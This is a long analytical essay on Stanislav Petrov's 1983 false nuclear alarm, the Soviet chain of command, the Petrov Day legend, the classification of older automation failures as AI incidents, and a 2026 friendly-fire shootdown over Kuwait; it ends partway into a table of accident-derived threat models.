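Twenty years before the Patriot crews acted on false reports of incoming missiles, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, Stanislav Petrov, received a similar report. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer at his command centre south of Moscow reported that American nuclear missiles were on their way, eventually five of them. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Many writers have credited him with preventing a nuclear war, and some have added that a machine in his place would have started one. The first claim depends on what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack, and the second on what the machine would have been authorised to do.

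### What the satellites saw

The radars ringing Soviet territory could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, which gave Soviet leaders at most about 15 minutes' warning. The Oko ("eye") satellites watched the American missile fields directly, and the military hoped they would extend the warning to about 30 minutes. Oko formally entered service in December 1982, but it was not fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), a summary based mainly on a book by the journalist David Hoffman.

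Each satellite carried an infrared sensor to detect the hot exhaust of a rising rocket. Sunlit clouds can also look bright in the infrared, so the designers made the satellites view the missile fields at a grazing angle, close to the edge of the Earth's disc. At that angle, reflected sunlight passed through so much air that the atmosphere normally absorbed it.

Forden and colleagues worked out how this arrangement could have failed. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up, near the top of its orbit. A line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have continued to the sun. If there were clouds high above the base, light from them had less air to cross. At that angle, the clouds could also have reflected sunlight straight at the sensor like mirrors, instead of scattering it in every direction. Different clouds would have lit up in turn,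 which would explain why the launches appeared one after another.

Forden and colleagues called this explanation a guess, although many people who retell the story state it as fact. Some evidence supports it. Podvig reports that a Soviet commission apparently blamed the software for misreading the signal in difficult lighting. The next year, the Soviet Union seems to have assigned another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle.

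A computer analysed the satellite's signals. In an interview for BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov recalled that it rated the reliability of the first alert as "highest" and that the wording changed from "launch" to "missile strike" as more launches appeared. Such a rating covers only the sources of error its designers thought of, so if they had not allowed for clouds that behave like mirrors, those clouds could not lower it.

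### What Petrov did

Petrov was a software engineer and the deputy head of the department of combat algorithms. He spent most of his time refining Oko's programs, but he also took regular 12-hour shifts in charge of the command centre to stay familiar with the system. The centre checked any warning from the satellites and reported its assessment to the headquarters of the early-warning army, so calling an alarm false was within his duties.

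Many English-language accounts go back to Hoffman's interviews with Petrov for a 1999 Washington Post story and later for his book *The Dead Hand*. When the siren sounded, the crew were in shock for about 15 seconds. They then checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But operators could also look directly at the picture from the satellite's sensor, and it did not confirm a launch. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on the 1999 story, Petrov made up his mind less than five minutes after the alarm began.

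Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles were far too few. A surprise attack seemed unlikely to him even in that tense autumn, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. He also knew that the new system was prone to false alarms. He spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", and popular versions tend to repeat that phrase and leave out the picture, his only direct evidence against the computer. He was far from certain, and The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015) quotes him as being "only 50/50".

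Accounts differ on whether Petrov kept the alarm to himself. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, writes that he later said he had defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity that works to reduce nuclear risks, has published both versions. In *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, Petrov decides not to inform his superiors, while in *The Man Who Saved the World* he pauses and then reports a false alarm.

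Petrov's words may have encouraged the idea that he withheld the alarm. He told the BBC that all he had to do was reach for the phone to the top commanders, but he couldn't move, which sounds as though nobody else would know of the alarm unless he called. In the 1999 story, however, the computer had already sent an alert to the General Staff, the high command of the Soviet armed forces. Forden and colleagues more cautiously considered this possible, because Petrov remembered officers calling him to ask for more information. Podvig, one of those colleagues, now thinks that the alarm apparently went all the way up automatically. The versions are compatible if the phone call was for Petrov to give his judgement of an alarm his superiors had already received. He would then have withheld only his confirmation, for a few minutes.

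The radars are another point of disagreement. Russia Matters lists their empty screens among Petrov's reasons, but the timing makes this doubtful. If the satellites gave 30 minutes' warning and the radars 15, a missile would have been in the air for about 15 minutes before any Soviet radar could detect it. Petrov decided in under five minutes according to the 1999 story, and had ten at most according to Russia Matters, so the screens would have been empty even during a real attack. They could hardly have justified his decision, though they could have reassured him later.

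General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces and made the incident public in the early 1990s, praised Petrov at first. Investigators then pressed Petrov on why he had written nothing in the log during the alarm. He replied that he had a phone in one hand and the intercom in the other, and no third hand. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reports that he was promised a reward but never got one, and that he received a reprimand over the paperwork and a new posting. Petrov thought that the investigators wanted a scapegoat, and that rewarding him would have meant blaming the influential scientists who had designed the system. In none of these accounts did his superiors punish him for calling the alarm false.

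### The people above him

Podvig disputes the belief that war would have followed if Petrov had judged differently. To make his case, he traces the steps between an alarm at Serpukhov-15 and a missile launch. He does not question Petrov's account or his good judgement.

| Level | What it did with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Satellite command centre at Serpukhov-15 (Petrov) | Checked the alarm and reported its assessment |
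| Headquarters of the early-warning army | Forwarded the alarm with its own assessment |
| Main command centre of the Air Defence Forces | Passed warnings to the General Staff |
| Command centre of the General Staff | Validated the alarm and called the country's leaders |
| Political and military leaders | Could issue a preliminary command and, later, a launch order |

The alarm apparently reached the General Staff without Petrov's help and before his assessment. He therefore could not start or stop the process on his own authority, but he could influence how seriously others took the alarm.

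At least three command centres above Petrov would then have had to accept the alarm, and their officers knew that the system was unreliable. False alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East, showing the equipment to a visiting party official, ran a training program that simulated a missile attack from China, without warning anyone. The alarm went to every higher command centre, and the headquarters of the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system treated an American missile path that the operators used for calibration as a real attack. Neither alarm set off the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

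The rocket forces showed similar scepticism. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty of their command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

Even if the General Staff had believed the 1983 alarm, it could not simply have fired. In peacetime the system was physically incapable of carrying out a launch order until the leaders issued a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for such an order. Podvig believes this required a conference call, almost certainly with others besides the General Secretary, the Soviet leader. Because the command was not an order to launch, the threshold for issuing it was not especially high.

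After that, by Podvig's account, the General Staff would have waited for proof of an attack, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. *Launch on warning* is the policy of firing after a warning of attack but before any warhead has landed. A high-level Soviet commission considered this policy in the late 1960s but chose to ride out an attack and then retaliate. The planners thought that American missiles were too inaccurate to destroy the Soviet arsenal and that Soviet radars could not give enough warning. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but only after the first explosions. It could retaliate even if most of its missiles were destroyed. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

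The 1978 alarm is good evidence for Podvig's view because a higher headquarters caught the mistake after it had reached the top. But somebody at the radar site could explain what caused that alarm. In 1983 the crew searched for a fault and found none, so officers higher up would have had less reason to dismiss a warning that Petrov had confirmed.

Podvig's account of the waiting policy has a weakness too. He relies largely on a book by Valery Yarynich, an expert on the command system, and on interviews with Gennady Khromov, who had inside knowledge of the Soviet strategic programmes. He also acknowledges that the equipment would have allowed a true launch on warning if the leaders had chosen one. Even if the leaders planned to wait, fear might have led them to act differently.

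### The case for a greater danger

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading expert on nuclear command, held that the Soviet Union did adopt launch on warning. In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) described it as an "accident-prone policy" that the Soviets had copied from the United States. He agreed with Podvig that they kept launch authority at the top rather than delegating it to generals in advance.

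Blair's argument rests on how easily an attack could have destroyed either government. A leadership that expects to die in the first minutes, or to lose contact with its missiles, cannot count on retaliating later. Blair thought both sides had therefore come to prefer striking first in a crisis, while their leaders and communications were intact. Lee Butler, an American general, described the resulting pressure from inside the US system. Official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave, but planners had built procedures that pushed the president to fire before it arrived. The same gap between policy and practice could have existed in Moscow.

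This argument also makes Petrov's best-known reason, that nobody would start a war with five missiles, seem weaker. Blair described declassified American studies which concluded that a small number of Soviet warheads could kill the leaders of the United States and cut off their means of sending launch orders. If a few American warheads could do the same to the Soviet Union, five missiles might have been the opening attack on Moscow.

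Other sources do not settle the disagreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* states that the Soviet command system was built on launch on warning. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in the 2001 book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, which Podvig edited, gives the main Soviet option as a "counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike", but adds that the decision would come only in response to a nuclear strike on the country. The chapter must therefore be using the phrase to mean a launch during an attack, but out of context the phrase would look like evidence for Blair. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) points out that Moscow never announced that it would rely mainly on retaliation, although it invested in submarines and mobile missiles that could survive a first strike.

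Podvig has better evidence about the Soviet procedure, because he describes its separate commands and conditions and cites people who knew the system. Blair's review has little detail on the Soviet side and doesn't discuss the 1983 alarm. Still, his account of the pressures on leaders is a good reason not to treat the written procedure as a guarantee.

Petrov's decision reduced the risk of war by roughly the chance that his superiors would have accepted a confirmed alarm, multiplied by the chance that leaders who accepted it would have fired before any explosion. If, purely for illustration, these chances were 1 in 10 and 1 in 2, confirming the alarm would have carried a 1 in 20 risk of war. If Podvig is right about the policy, the chance of firing might fall to 1 in 1,000, and the risk of war to 1 in 10,000. If Blair is right, the chance of firing was higher, but it doesn't follow that the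 command centres would have believed in an attack by five missiles.

Russia Matters cites an estimate of about 100 million deaths on the first day of a full-scale war. Even at the smaller figure, a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected number of deaths would be 10,000. Petrov's report could therefore have been extremely valuable even if the world would very probably have survived without it.

### From a newspaper story to Petrov Day

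The 1999 Washington Post story brought Petrov's own version to many American readers. Forden and colleagues retold it a year later and praised Petrov as an unsung hero, but they drew no lesson about intelligent machines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, brought the story to a new audience with *9/26 is Petrov Day* (2007), which proposed that people mark the anniversary by taking a minute not to destroy the world. The essay is on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, and Lizka (2022) reposted the full text on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yudkowsky states flatly that Soviet policy was launch on warning, and he writes that Petrov rejected the alarm "based solely" on the small number of missiles. But he also says plainly that Petrov's superiors would have decided whether to start a war, which many later versions omit.

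The essay mentions a large screen flashing the word "START". In a comment below the essay, a reader who had heard Petrov interviewed in Russian said the screen had shown the Russian word *start*, and compared it to the label on an on/off button. But the Russian word also means the launch of a rocket, and the BBC translated it as "launch". The word described what the satellite had apparently detected, although in English it looks like a command to begin a war.

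Other readers corrected the story and embellished it. One pointed out that Petrov had also mentioned that the system was new and that radar had not confirmed its warning. Another was glad that he "didn't push the button", and a third said he had written the instructions for a red button, which would have required him to start the war. Petrov did work on the system's algorithms, so that last version was partly true. The essay also mentioned a forthcoming film, *The Red Button and the Man Who Saved the World*, whose title is another obvious source for the button. When some readers objected that a nuclear war would not literally have destroyed the world, Yudkowsky conceded the point.

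People later began marking the anniversary with a ritual. *Petrov Day is September 26* describes a ceremony at Citadel, a shared house in the Boston area whose residents belonged to the community around LessWrong. The ceremony was meant to make catastrophic risk emotionally vivid by placing it in history. According to LessWrong's *Petrov Day*, the site has regularly held an event since 2019 in which some users can take down its front page for a day.

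A game like this teaches restraint, but it changes Petrov's situation. A LessWrong user who presses the button takes the page down at once, with no superior to check the decision, and every player knows that the community wants the page to stay up. Petrov, who had no such button, had to give his superiors an answer he wasn't sure of, and he could have expected trouble for being wrong either way.

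In the comments on the 2007 essay, a reader named Carl Shulman suggested a prize for people who avert disasters, with Petrov as the first winner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom liked the idea and promised to send Petrov a small donation. Eleven years later, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with nuclear war and AI among other risks, gave its Future of Life Award to Petrov, who had died in 2017. EA Forum's *Stanislav Petrov* lists the award and adds that the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre Bostrom directed, named a room after Petrov. The award closely resembles Shulman's suggestion, but that alone does not show that the suggestion led to it.

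In 2018, Paul Scharre opened *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons, with Petrov's response to the 1983 false alarm. He wrote that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do. The book brought the alarm into the debate on military AI, and the AI Incident Database has since listed the incident.

The heroic version was still in use in 2025. A *2025 Petrov day speech* on LessWrong honours "a great man who saved the world". Korducki's History.com article, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), uses the more careful verb "helped", though a line under the headline still credits Petrov's intuition. Petrov himself resisted the praise, telling TIME in 2015, "Nonsense! I was just doing my job."

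### What the retellings added

Writers usually add that Petrov disobeyed. NTI says he acted "despite protocol", and the Arms Control Association says he defied it. But a centre that has to validate warnings must be free to reject them, and Petrov told the BBC that no rule limited how long officers could think before reporting a strike. Still, the system may well have been designed on the assumption that officers would trust it, and Petrov clearly felt pressure to confirm the alarm. The story of disobedience probably grew out of his reprimand. Yudkowsky wrote that Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to follow procedure, which is accurate if the procedure was filling in the log, though most readers will imagine something more dramatic.

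A more consequential addition is that Petrov alone decided whether there would be a war. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) credits his quick thinking with having "averted nuclear war". Russia Matters reports that the alerts went automatically to the General Staff, but still gives Petrov the final judgement on whether an attack was under way. Practical Ethics' *Petrov Day* (2014), on an Oxford University blog, opens by saying that the human species nearly ended that night, and describes the official strategy as an immediate counter-attack. All three versions shorten the chain of command between Petrov and a launch order, so that his report seems almost equivalent to the order itself.

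A short account can describe Petrov's report without presenting it as the decision that prevented war. Chatham House, a British think tank, writes that Petrov passed the information on as a false alarm, which eased a situation that could have led to a preliminary command. Chatham House credits him with reducing a danger and correctly identifies that command as the next step he helped to prevent.

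The dramatic version could become more accurate if Russia moved to launch on warning, because an officer in Petrov's position would then have fewer safeguards behind him. In 2020 Russia's published nuclear doctrine began to list reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against the country as grounds for using nuclear weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant partly to keep opponents guessing, but he has no doubt that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

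### A machine in his place

If "in his place" means in Petrov's job, a machine could not have launched anything, because Petrov couldn't. It could only have sent a wrong assessment up the chain. The computer had apparently already sent one to the General Staff by itself, and there is no evidence that anyone there prepared to act on it. But Petrov's correction arrived a few minutes later, so this is an imperfect test of what a machine in his job would have caused.

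The counterfactual therefore requires a machine with far more authority than Petrov had. In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed giving a machine nearly that much authority. Under the arrangement that writers often call the Dead Hand, a reserve command post might have issued a launch order automatically, but only after the leaders had issued a preliminary command. The system would also have had to detect nuclear explosions and establish that the leaders and the General Staff's central command post were lost. According to Podvig, the idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated in this mode. None of those conditions was met on 26 September 1983, so even the most automated launch system that the Soviet Union is known to have considered would not have issued a launch order.

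The story also requires a machine that relies only on what the satellite detected, though an engineer could easily have built in more. Petrov's main reason for judging the alarm false was that five missiles were too few for a real attack, and a programmer can express that as a minimum number. The warning system already distinguished between a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch. A rule could also have required confirmation from radar, which would have arrived about 15 minutes after the supposed launches and exposed the error. As with the Vincennes, what an automatic system would have done depends on its firing rules, which in this case are made up by the person telling the story.

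Scharre's answer that the machine would have followed its program is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it would have launched. But it does not show that the machine would have done worse than Petrov. A cautious program would also have reported a false alarm, and a reckless officer might have confirmed the attack.

The argument is strongest for errors that no designer foresaw. Petrov did not know about the clouds. He rejected the alarm because the situation made little sense to him, the picture did not support it, and he knew how hastily the system had entered service. A program can require several kinds of evidence, but its designers have to decide in advance which kinds will count. A person who can draw on knowledge from outside the machine, and who can speak up before others do something irreversible, is a useful safeguard. That is a good reason to keep people in such positions,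 but it does not show that human judgement is generally safer.

The safeguard also depends on operators' distrust of the system, which engineers may reduce by improving it. Petrov was suspicious partly because Oko was new and often wrong. Podvig says this poor reputation helped reduce the danger because operators expected malfunctions. After the designers corrected the fault, the system deserved more trust, and the next officer on duty had less reason to question a rare mistake.

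### The operators nobody remembers

No country has launched a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union, Russia or the United States, so every alarm of such an attack has been false, and every operator who doubted one was right. An officer who dismissed all alarms without looking at the screen would have the same perfect record as Petrov. These alarms can show that doubt was harmless in practice, but not that people are good at telling a false alarm from a real one.

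*Petrov Day 2024* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that Petrov would not look so virtuous if he had been wrong, so the quality people admire in him is hard to separate from the outcome. It adds that someone more humble about his own knowledge would have followed orders.

People have also avoided disaster by trusting a machine. In 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters displayed a massive Soviet attack because software for simulating one had somehow entered the live system. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies in Moscow credits early-warning satellites with showing that the alarm was false, since none of them detected a launch. It adds that the satellites' most important role has been to assure American leaders that nobody has fired. The people who trusted the satellites were as right as Petrov, though they have no holiday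 like the one that commemorates him.

In 2003, Patriot crews trusted correct information about the nine Iraqi missiles their batteries destroyed, but the public remembers almost nothing about those cases. Someone who looks only at the famous cases will find an officer who was right to doubt his system in 1983 and crews who were wrong to trust theirs in 2003, and may conclude that operators should distrust their machines more.

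How much operators should trust a warning depends on the consequences of being wrong. If the missiles in 1983 had been real and Petrov had called them false, Soviet leaders would have lost some time to prepare. By Podvig's account, they were going to wait for the first explosions anyway, so the loss would have been limited. Under the policy that Blair described, they could have lost their chance to retaliate. A Patriot crew that wrongly dismisses a ballistic missile has no such margin, because nobody further up the chain of command can make up for the delay.

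## How older automation failures came to be listed as AI incidents

The alarm that Petrov dismissed is now number 27 in the AI Incident Database, although the computers at Serpukhov-15 followed rules that engineers had written. Such a listing can present a rule-following system as AI without changing any of the events in the story.

### Incident 27

The database collects published reports. Anybody can submit one, and an editor files it under an existing incident or creates a new one. Analysts then classify the incident under fixed headings, such as the system's purpose, its technique and how it failed.

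The database defines an AI incident as an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. It defines AI broadly as a machine's ability to do things that normally seem to need human intelligence, such as recognising patterns. Hand-written rules also count if people have handed decisions over to them. The 1983 alarm can qualify as pattern recognition, but it fits the criterion of handed-over decisions poorly, because the computer only informed Petrov and his superiors. The Therac-25 would fit that criterion better, since AECL relied on software for safety checks that hardware used to perform.

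In a developer's test copy of the AI Incident Database, *Incident 27* lists the AI technique as "Oko satellites, image recognition". The technical failures listed are noise in the data or its labels, a limited dataset and a "black swan event", with "generalization failure" as a further possibility. Most of these are machine learning terms. Labels identify what a model's training examples show, and a generalization failure is a trained model's failure on cases unlike those examples. But nobody had trained the Oko program on examples. If Forden and colleagues are right, it failed because the satellite, the clouds and the sun lined up in a way its designers had not allowed for.

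The term "image recognition" is literally defensible, because the computer searched a sensor's signals for signs of a launch, but a reader today will probably imagine a neural network. By Petrov's account, the people on duty also looked at the satellite's picture that night, and they judged more accurately than the computer whether there had been a launch.

Other fields contain careless errors. The line at the top, apparently assembled by software from the rest of the entry, is an allegation that the Soviet Union deployed an AI system "which harmed All Life on Earth". Further down, the same event is listed as a near miss. The entry also lists the United States, alongside the Soviet Union, as a supplier of the technology.

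The entry is based on 27 reports, 21 of them from 2017 or 2018, when newspapers covered Petrov's death and the alarm's 35th anniversary. Many are obituaries. The reports include Wikipedia's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident* (2003) but not the technical article by Forden and colleagues. The Wikipedia article describes an immediate nuclear counter-attack as compulsory under Soviet strategy, which Podvig disputes, and acknowledges that accounts differ on whether Petrov notified his superiors. Vox's *35 years ago today, one man saved us from world-ending nuclear war* (2018) states that he "did not report the incoming strike", while the database's own description says he phoned his superiors.

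In that description, Petrov also decides against "calling for a counterstrike", though calling for one was not his job. It puts the clouds over North Dakota, but the base in Forden and colleagues' calculation was in Montana. It also dates the first public report to 1998, several years after General Votintsev disclosed the incident. An editor who relies on anniversary articles will tend to repeat their mistakes, and adding more such articles won't correct them.

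The database also lists the Patriot missile system, for shooting down an F/A-18 in 2003 and for the clock fault at Dhahran in 1991. Its criteria are broad enough that an editor could also justify entries for the Therac-25 and the Vincennes.

### Yampolskiy's timeline

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had already classed the 1983 alarm as an AI failure in a timeline he published in a 2016 paper on AI safety and cybersecurity. The timeline starts in 1959 with the General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program that could not solve real-world problems. The next entry after the Soviet alarm is the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, so the timeline omits the Therac-25, the Vincennes and Patriot. Most of the entries are from 2015 and 2016, including a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter.

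Yampolskiy meant to collect only mistakes produced by the intelligence that a system was designed to show, and he divided them into mistakes made while learning and mistakes made while performing. Oko can only have made the second kind, and Patriot made the same kind when it classified a Tornado jet as a missile. It is hard to think of a rule that would include the Soviet false alarm but exclude the Patriot error. The selection probably reflects which stories were well known.

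Yampolskiy used the list to argue that AI failures would become steadily more frequent and more serious. He may well have been right, but a list like this is poor evidence for a trend, because the slope can change with how events are classified and counted, even if the machines do not. The timeline has a 27-year gap that would contain nine events if the six Therac-25 overdoses, the Vincennes shootdown and the two Patriot shootdowns were counted separately. If those systems are not AI, then neither is the one behind the 1983 alarm, and the list loses one of its few early entries.

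### Testing the four systems against a definition

Since November 2023, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has defined an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. Many governments have borrowed the OECD's definition. Under it, AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment, so a system need not keep learning to qualify.

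All four systems took in data, served a purpose and produced outputs that could affect the world. The word "infers" is harder to apply because it can be read in two ways. On a wide reading, a system infers whenever it works out something that its input does not state, such as that a moving object is a missile. On a narrow reading, it must also have worked out how to get from input to output, instead of following a method that a programmer wrote out in full.

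| System | What the computer produced | Wide reading of "infers" | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Beam and turntable settings, and permission to fire | Fails | Fails |
| Aegis | Tracks of aircraft, with position, height and speed | Passes | Fails |
| Patriot | A classification of each object and, in automatic mode, a decision to engage | Passes | Fails |
| Oko | A report of a launch, with a reliability rating | Passes | Fails |

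The Therac-25 looked up settings that matched the operator's entries and checked them against fixed conditions. If that counts as inference, a thermostat also counts as AI. Whether the other three cases count as AI depends on the meaning of "inference", and none of the four qualifies under both readings of the word.

Even if a system passes the test, an accident involving it is not necessarily an AI failure. Aegis tracked Flight 655 correctly, but the crew misidentified the plane.

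Official texts support both readings of "infers". The OECD's 2024 explanatory memorandum favours the wide reading because it counts systems built on human-coded knowledge as AI, alongside machine learning. The European Union's AI Act adopted almost the same definition, but its preamble favours the narrow reading by excluding systems that only execute rules written by people. The OECD's 2019 definition did not contain the word. It required only that a system make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence an environment, and Oko would easily have met it. On the narrow reading, Oko stopped counting as AI when the wording changed in 2023.

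### Whether the old cases belong in the list

The best reason to include older automation failures is that the person supervising a machine faces much the same problem whether or not it uses machine learning. Petrov had a high-confidence report, little time and few means of checking it. His position would have been no easier if a trained network had produced the report. A catalogue that began with machine learning would leave out decades of experience with this problem, and designers of new systems might have to relearn its lessons.

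Writers can compare that experience with AI without calling the older machine AI, and readers can then examine the comparison and reject it. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) opens with the Tornado, then argues that what was once an engineering failure can now lie in "training data and model weights". Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses the events of 2003 to introduce new types of error that AI may bring.

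When a database lists Oko under generalization failures, the entry doesn't show that the label rests on a comparison with trained models. A researcher who searches that category to learn how trained models fail will find Oko among the results. The usual advice for such failures is to train the model on more varied examples. The Soviets apparently responded by watching the same missile fields from another angle, which was sensible but had nothing to do with training. A few cases like this could lead researchers to mistake failures of rule-based systems for evidence about learned ones.

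Counts over time are also misleading. Reports plotted by year of publication show a surge of interest in AI failures in 2017 and 2018, partly because the death of a retired Soviet officer prompted new articles about an old incident. Plotting incidents by the year they happened makes the early years look almost free of accidents, because editors have added only a few famous cases from the 1980s and far more from recent years. A field recording whether the system had learned from data would solve much of this, since researchers could keep the old cases for studying supervision and exclude them when counting machine learning failures.

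### Three aircraft over Kuwait

People can also label an accident as AI-related before anyone has investigated it. On 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and announced an investigation. It did not identify the weapon, and "air defenses" can mean fighters as well as missile batteries.

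Three days before the shootdown, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models without limits on autonomous weapons. flyingpenguin's *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire* (2026), a blog post published on the day of the shootdown, linked the two events. It said the wreckage had been "put there by a machine that made a predictable error", with no human able to stop it in time. Yet the blogger also asked whether the weapon had been a Patriot, whether it had been in automatic mode and who had authorised that. Without those answers, nobody could know that a machine had made the decision. The post grouped the Kuwait shootdown with the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Navy's loss of an F/A-18 in 2024 as "the same failure mode".

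Other early commentary drew on the same precedent. EurAsian Times' *U.S. Loses Three F-15 Jets in a Single Day* argued that the losses would show how little air defence had improved since 2003, but only if an inquiry confirmed friendly fire. BoltFlight's *Three F-15E Strike Eagles Down Over Kuwait* placed Patriot "at the center of a friendly fire investigation", although CENTCOM had not mentioned Patriot.

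On 3 March the Wall Street Journal reported a different explanation. According to three people familiar with the initial reports, a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Rogoway (2026), the editor of the defence news site TWZ, relayed this account but could not confirm it. Rogoway thought it fitted the damage visible in a video, and the survival of all six crew, better than a large ground-launched missile did.

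The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) added that one F-15E had been flying straight and level when it was hit. An F-15E can detect the radar of a radar-guided missile but has no sensor to warn of a heat-seeking one. The small explosion also suggested the heat-seeking Sidewinder, whose warhead weighs about 9 kilograms, compared with 20 or more for the radar-guided missiles an F/A-18 might carry.

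New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* appeared on 5 March 2026. Its writer knew of the fighter report but set it aside because "the general consensus" pointed to a Patriot. The article noted that Patriots in the Gulf were there chiefly to stop ballistic missiles, which look quite different from an F-15 on a sensor, and said it was unclear why the software would confuse them. This was a reason to doubt that a Patriot had fired, but the writer treated it as a puzzle about the Patriot system. The article ended with a warning about AI, while conceding that the cause might never be known.

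Another video came out a day later. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) judged it probably genuine, though unconfirmed. It showed an F/A-18 and a burning F-15E well within sight of each other. A former F/A-18 pilot said that a Sidewinder launches when the pilot presses the trigger, and that he could imagine one accidental launch but not three. The only honest mistake he could suggest was that a ground controller had wrongly directed the Kuwaiti pilot, who had then "seen what he wanted to see", and he found even that barely plausible. That would be scenario fulfilment again, but he was not there and was guessing. The article compared the shootdown to a 1994 case in which two American F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq after misidentifying them by eye, killing 26 people. If a fighter was responsible, that case is a closer match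 than any of the Patriot shootdowns in 2003.

Trump (2026) then supported the Patriot version. In *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session at the Future Investment Initiative*, he told a Miami audience on 27 March that the Kuwaitis had "wasted three great Patriot missiles". The remark is evidence, because a president has access to reports that journalists do not, but he made it as an aside in a joke about an ally and gave no details.

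*Truth be told*, a guest column in All Israel News, presents the remark as proof that the fighter story was false and perhaps a cover-up of an AI failure. The argument depends on treating Patriot's automation as AI, for which the column cites Hawley's *Patriot Wars*. The column also claims that the former F/A-18 pilot said the fighter story "bordered on implausible". He had doubted that a pilot could make such a mistake three times, but had not questioned that a fighter fired the missiles.

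Later reporting has mostly favoured the explanation that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Naylor (2026), in *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior*, cited current and former Air Force officials and again named a Kuwaiti F/A-18. On 17 June, three men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots claimed that their low-level raid on an American base had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reported the claim and noted that the account of a single F/A-18 remained uncorroborated. The men's claim adds little support for that account, since they had an interest in taking credit and could have read about the Kuwaiti fighter in the news.

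No official explanation has settled the matter. In June, The Aviationist's *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown* (2026) still listed the pilot's failure to identify the F-15Es as the main open question. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, records three aircraft lost to friendly fire and gives no cause. The ground-based version still appears in commentary. Laird, in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, describes operators misreading a cluttered radar picture and uses the case to argue that allies need to share one picture of the sky.

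On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake. According to *Why Modern Militaries Still Struggle with Friendly Fire* (Abraham, 2026), the Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The change may make the next such case harder to find by searching for the older term.

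On the present evidence, a Kuwaiti pilot probably fired at the three F-15Es. Automation may still have contributed, for instance if the electronic identification failed or a controller passed on bad radar data, but none of the reporting points to an AI system. If an inquiry finds that a Patriot battery was responsible, the commentators of 2 March will still need to know which mode it was in, how its computer had classified the aircraft and whether a person approved the shots. These details differed between two Patriot shootdowns that happened ten days apart in 2003.

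## From accident stories to threat models

The commentators who blamed a Patriot for the losses over Kuwait already had a threat model, a general idea of how automated weapons go wrong, and the 2003 shootdowns were its best-known example. Each of the four old accidents now supports a threat model.

Four threat models drawn from accident stories recur in writing about AI. Three appear together in Scharre's think tank report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). The fourth comes from Leveson and Turner's investigation of the Therac-25.

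| Threat model | Causal chain | Accident cited | Who generalised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting supervisor | A machine is usually right, so its operator stops checking it and approves a rare mistake | Patriot and the Tornado | Hawley, then Scharre |
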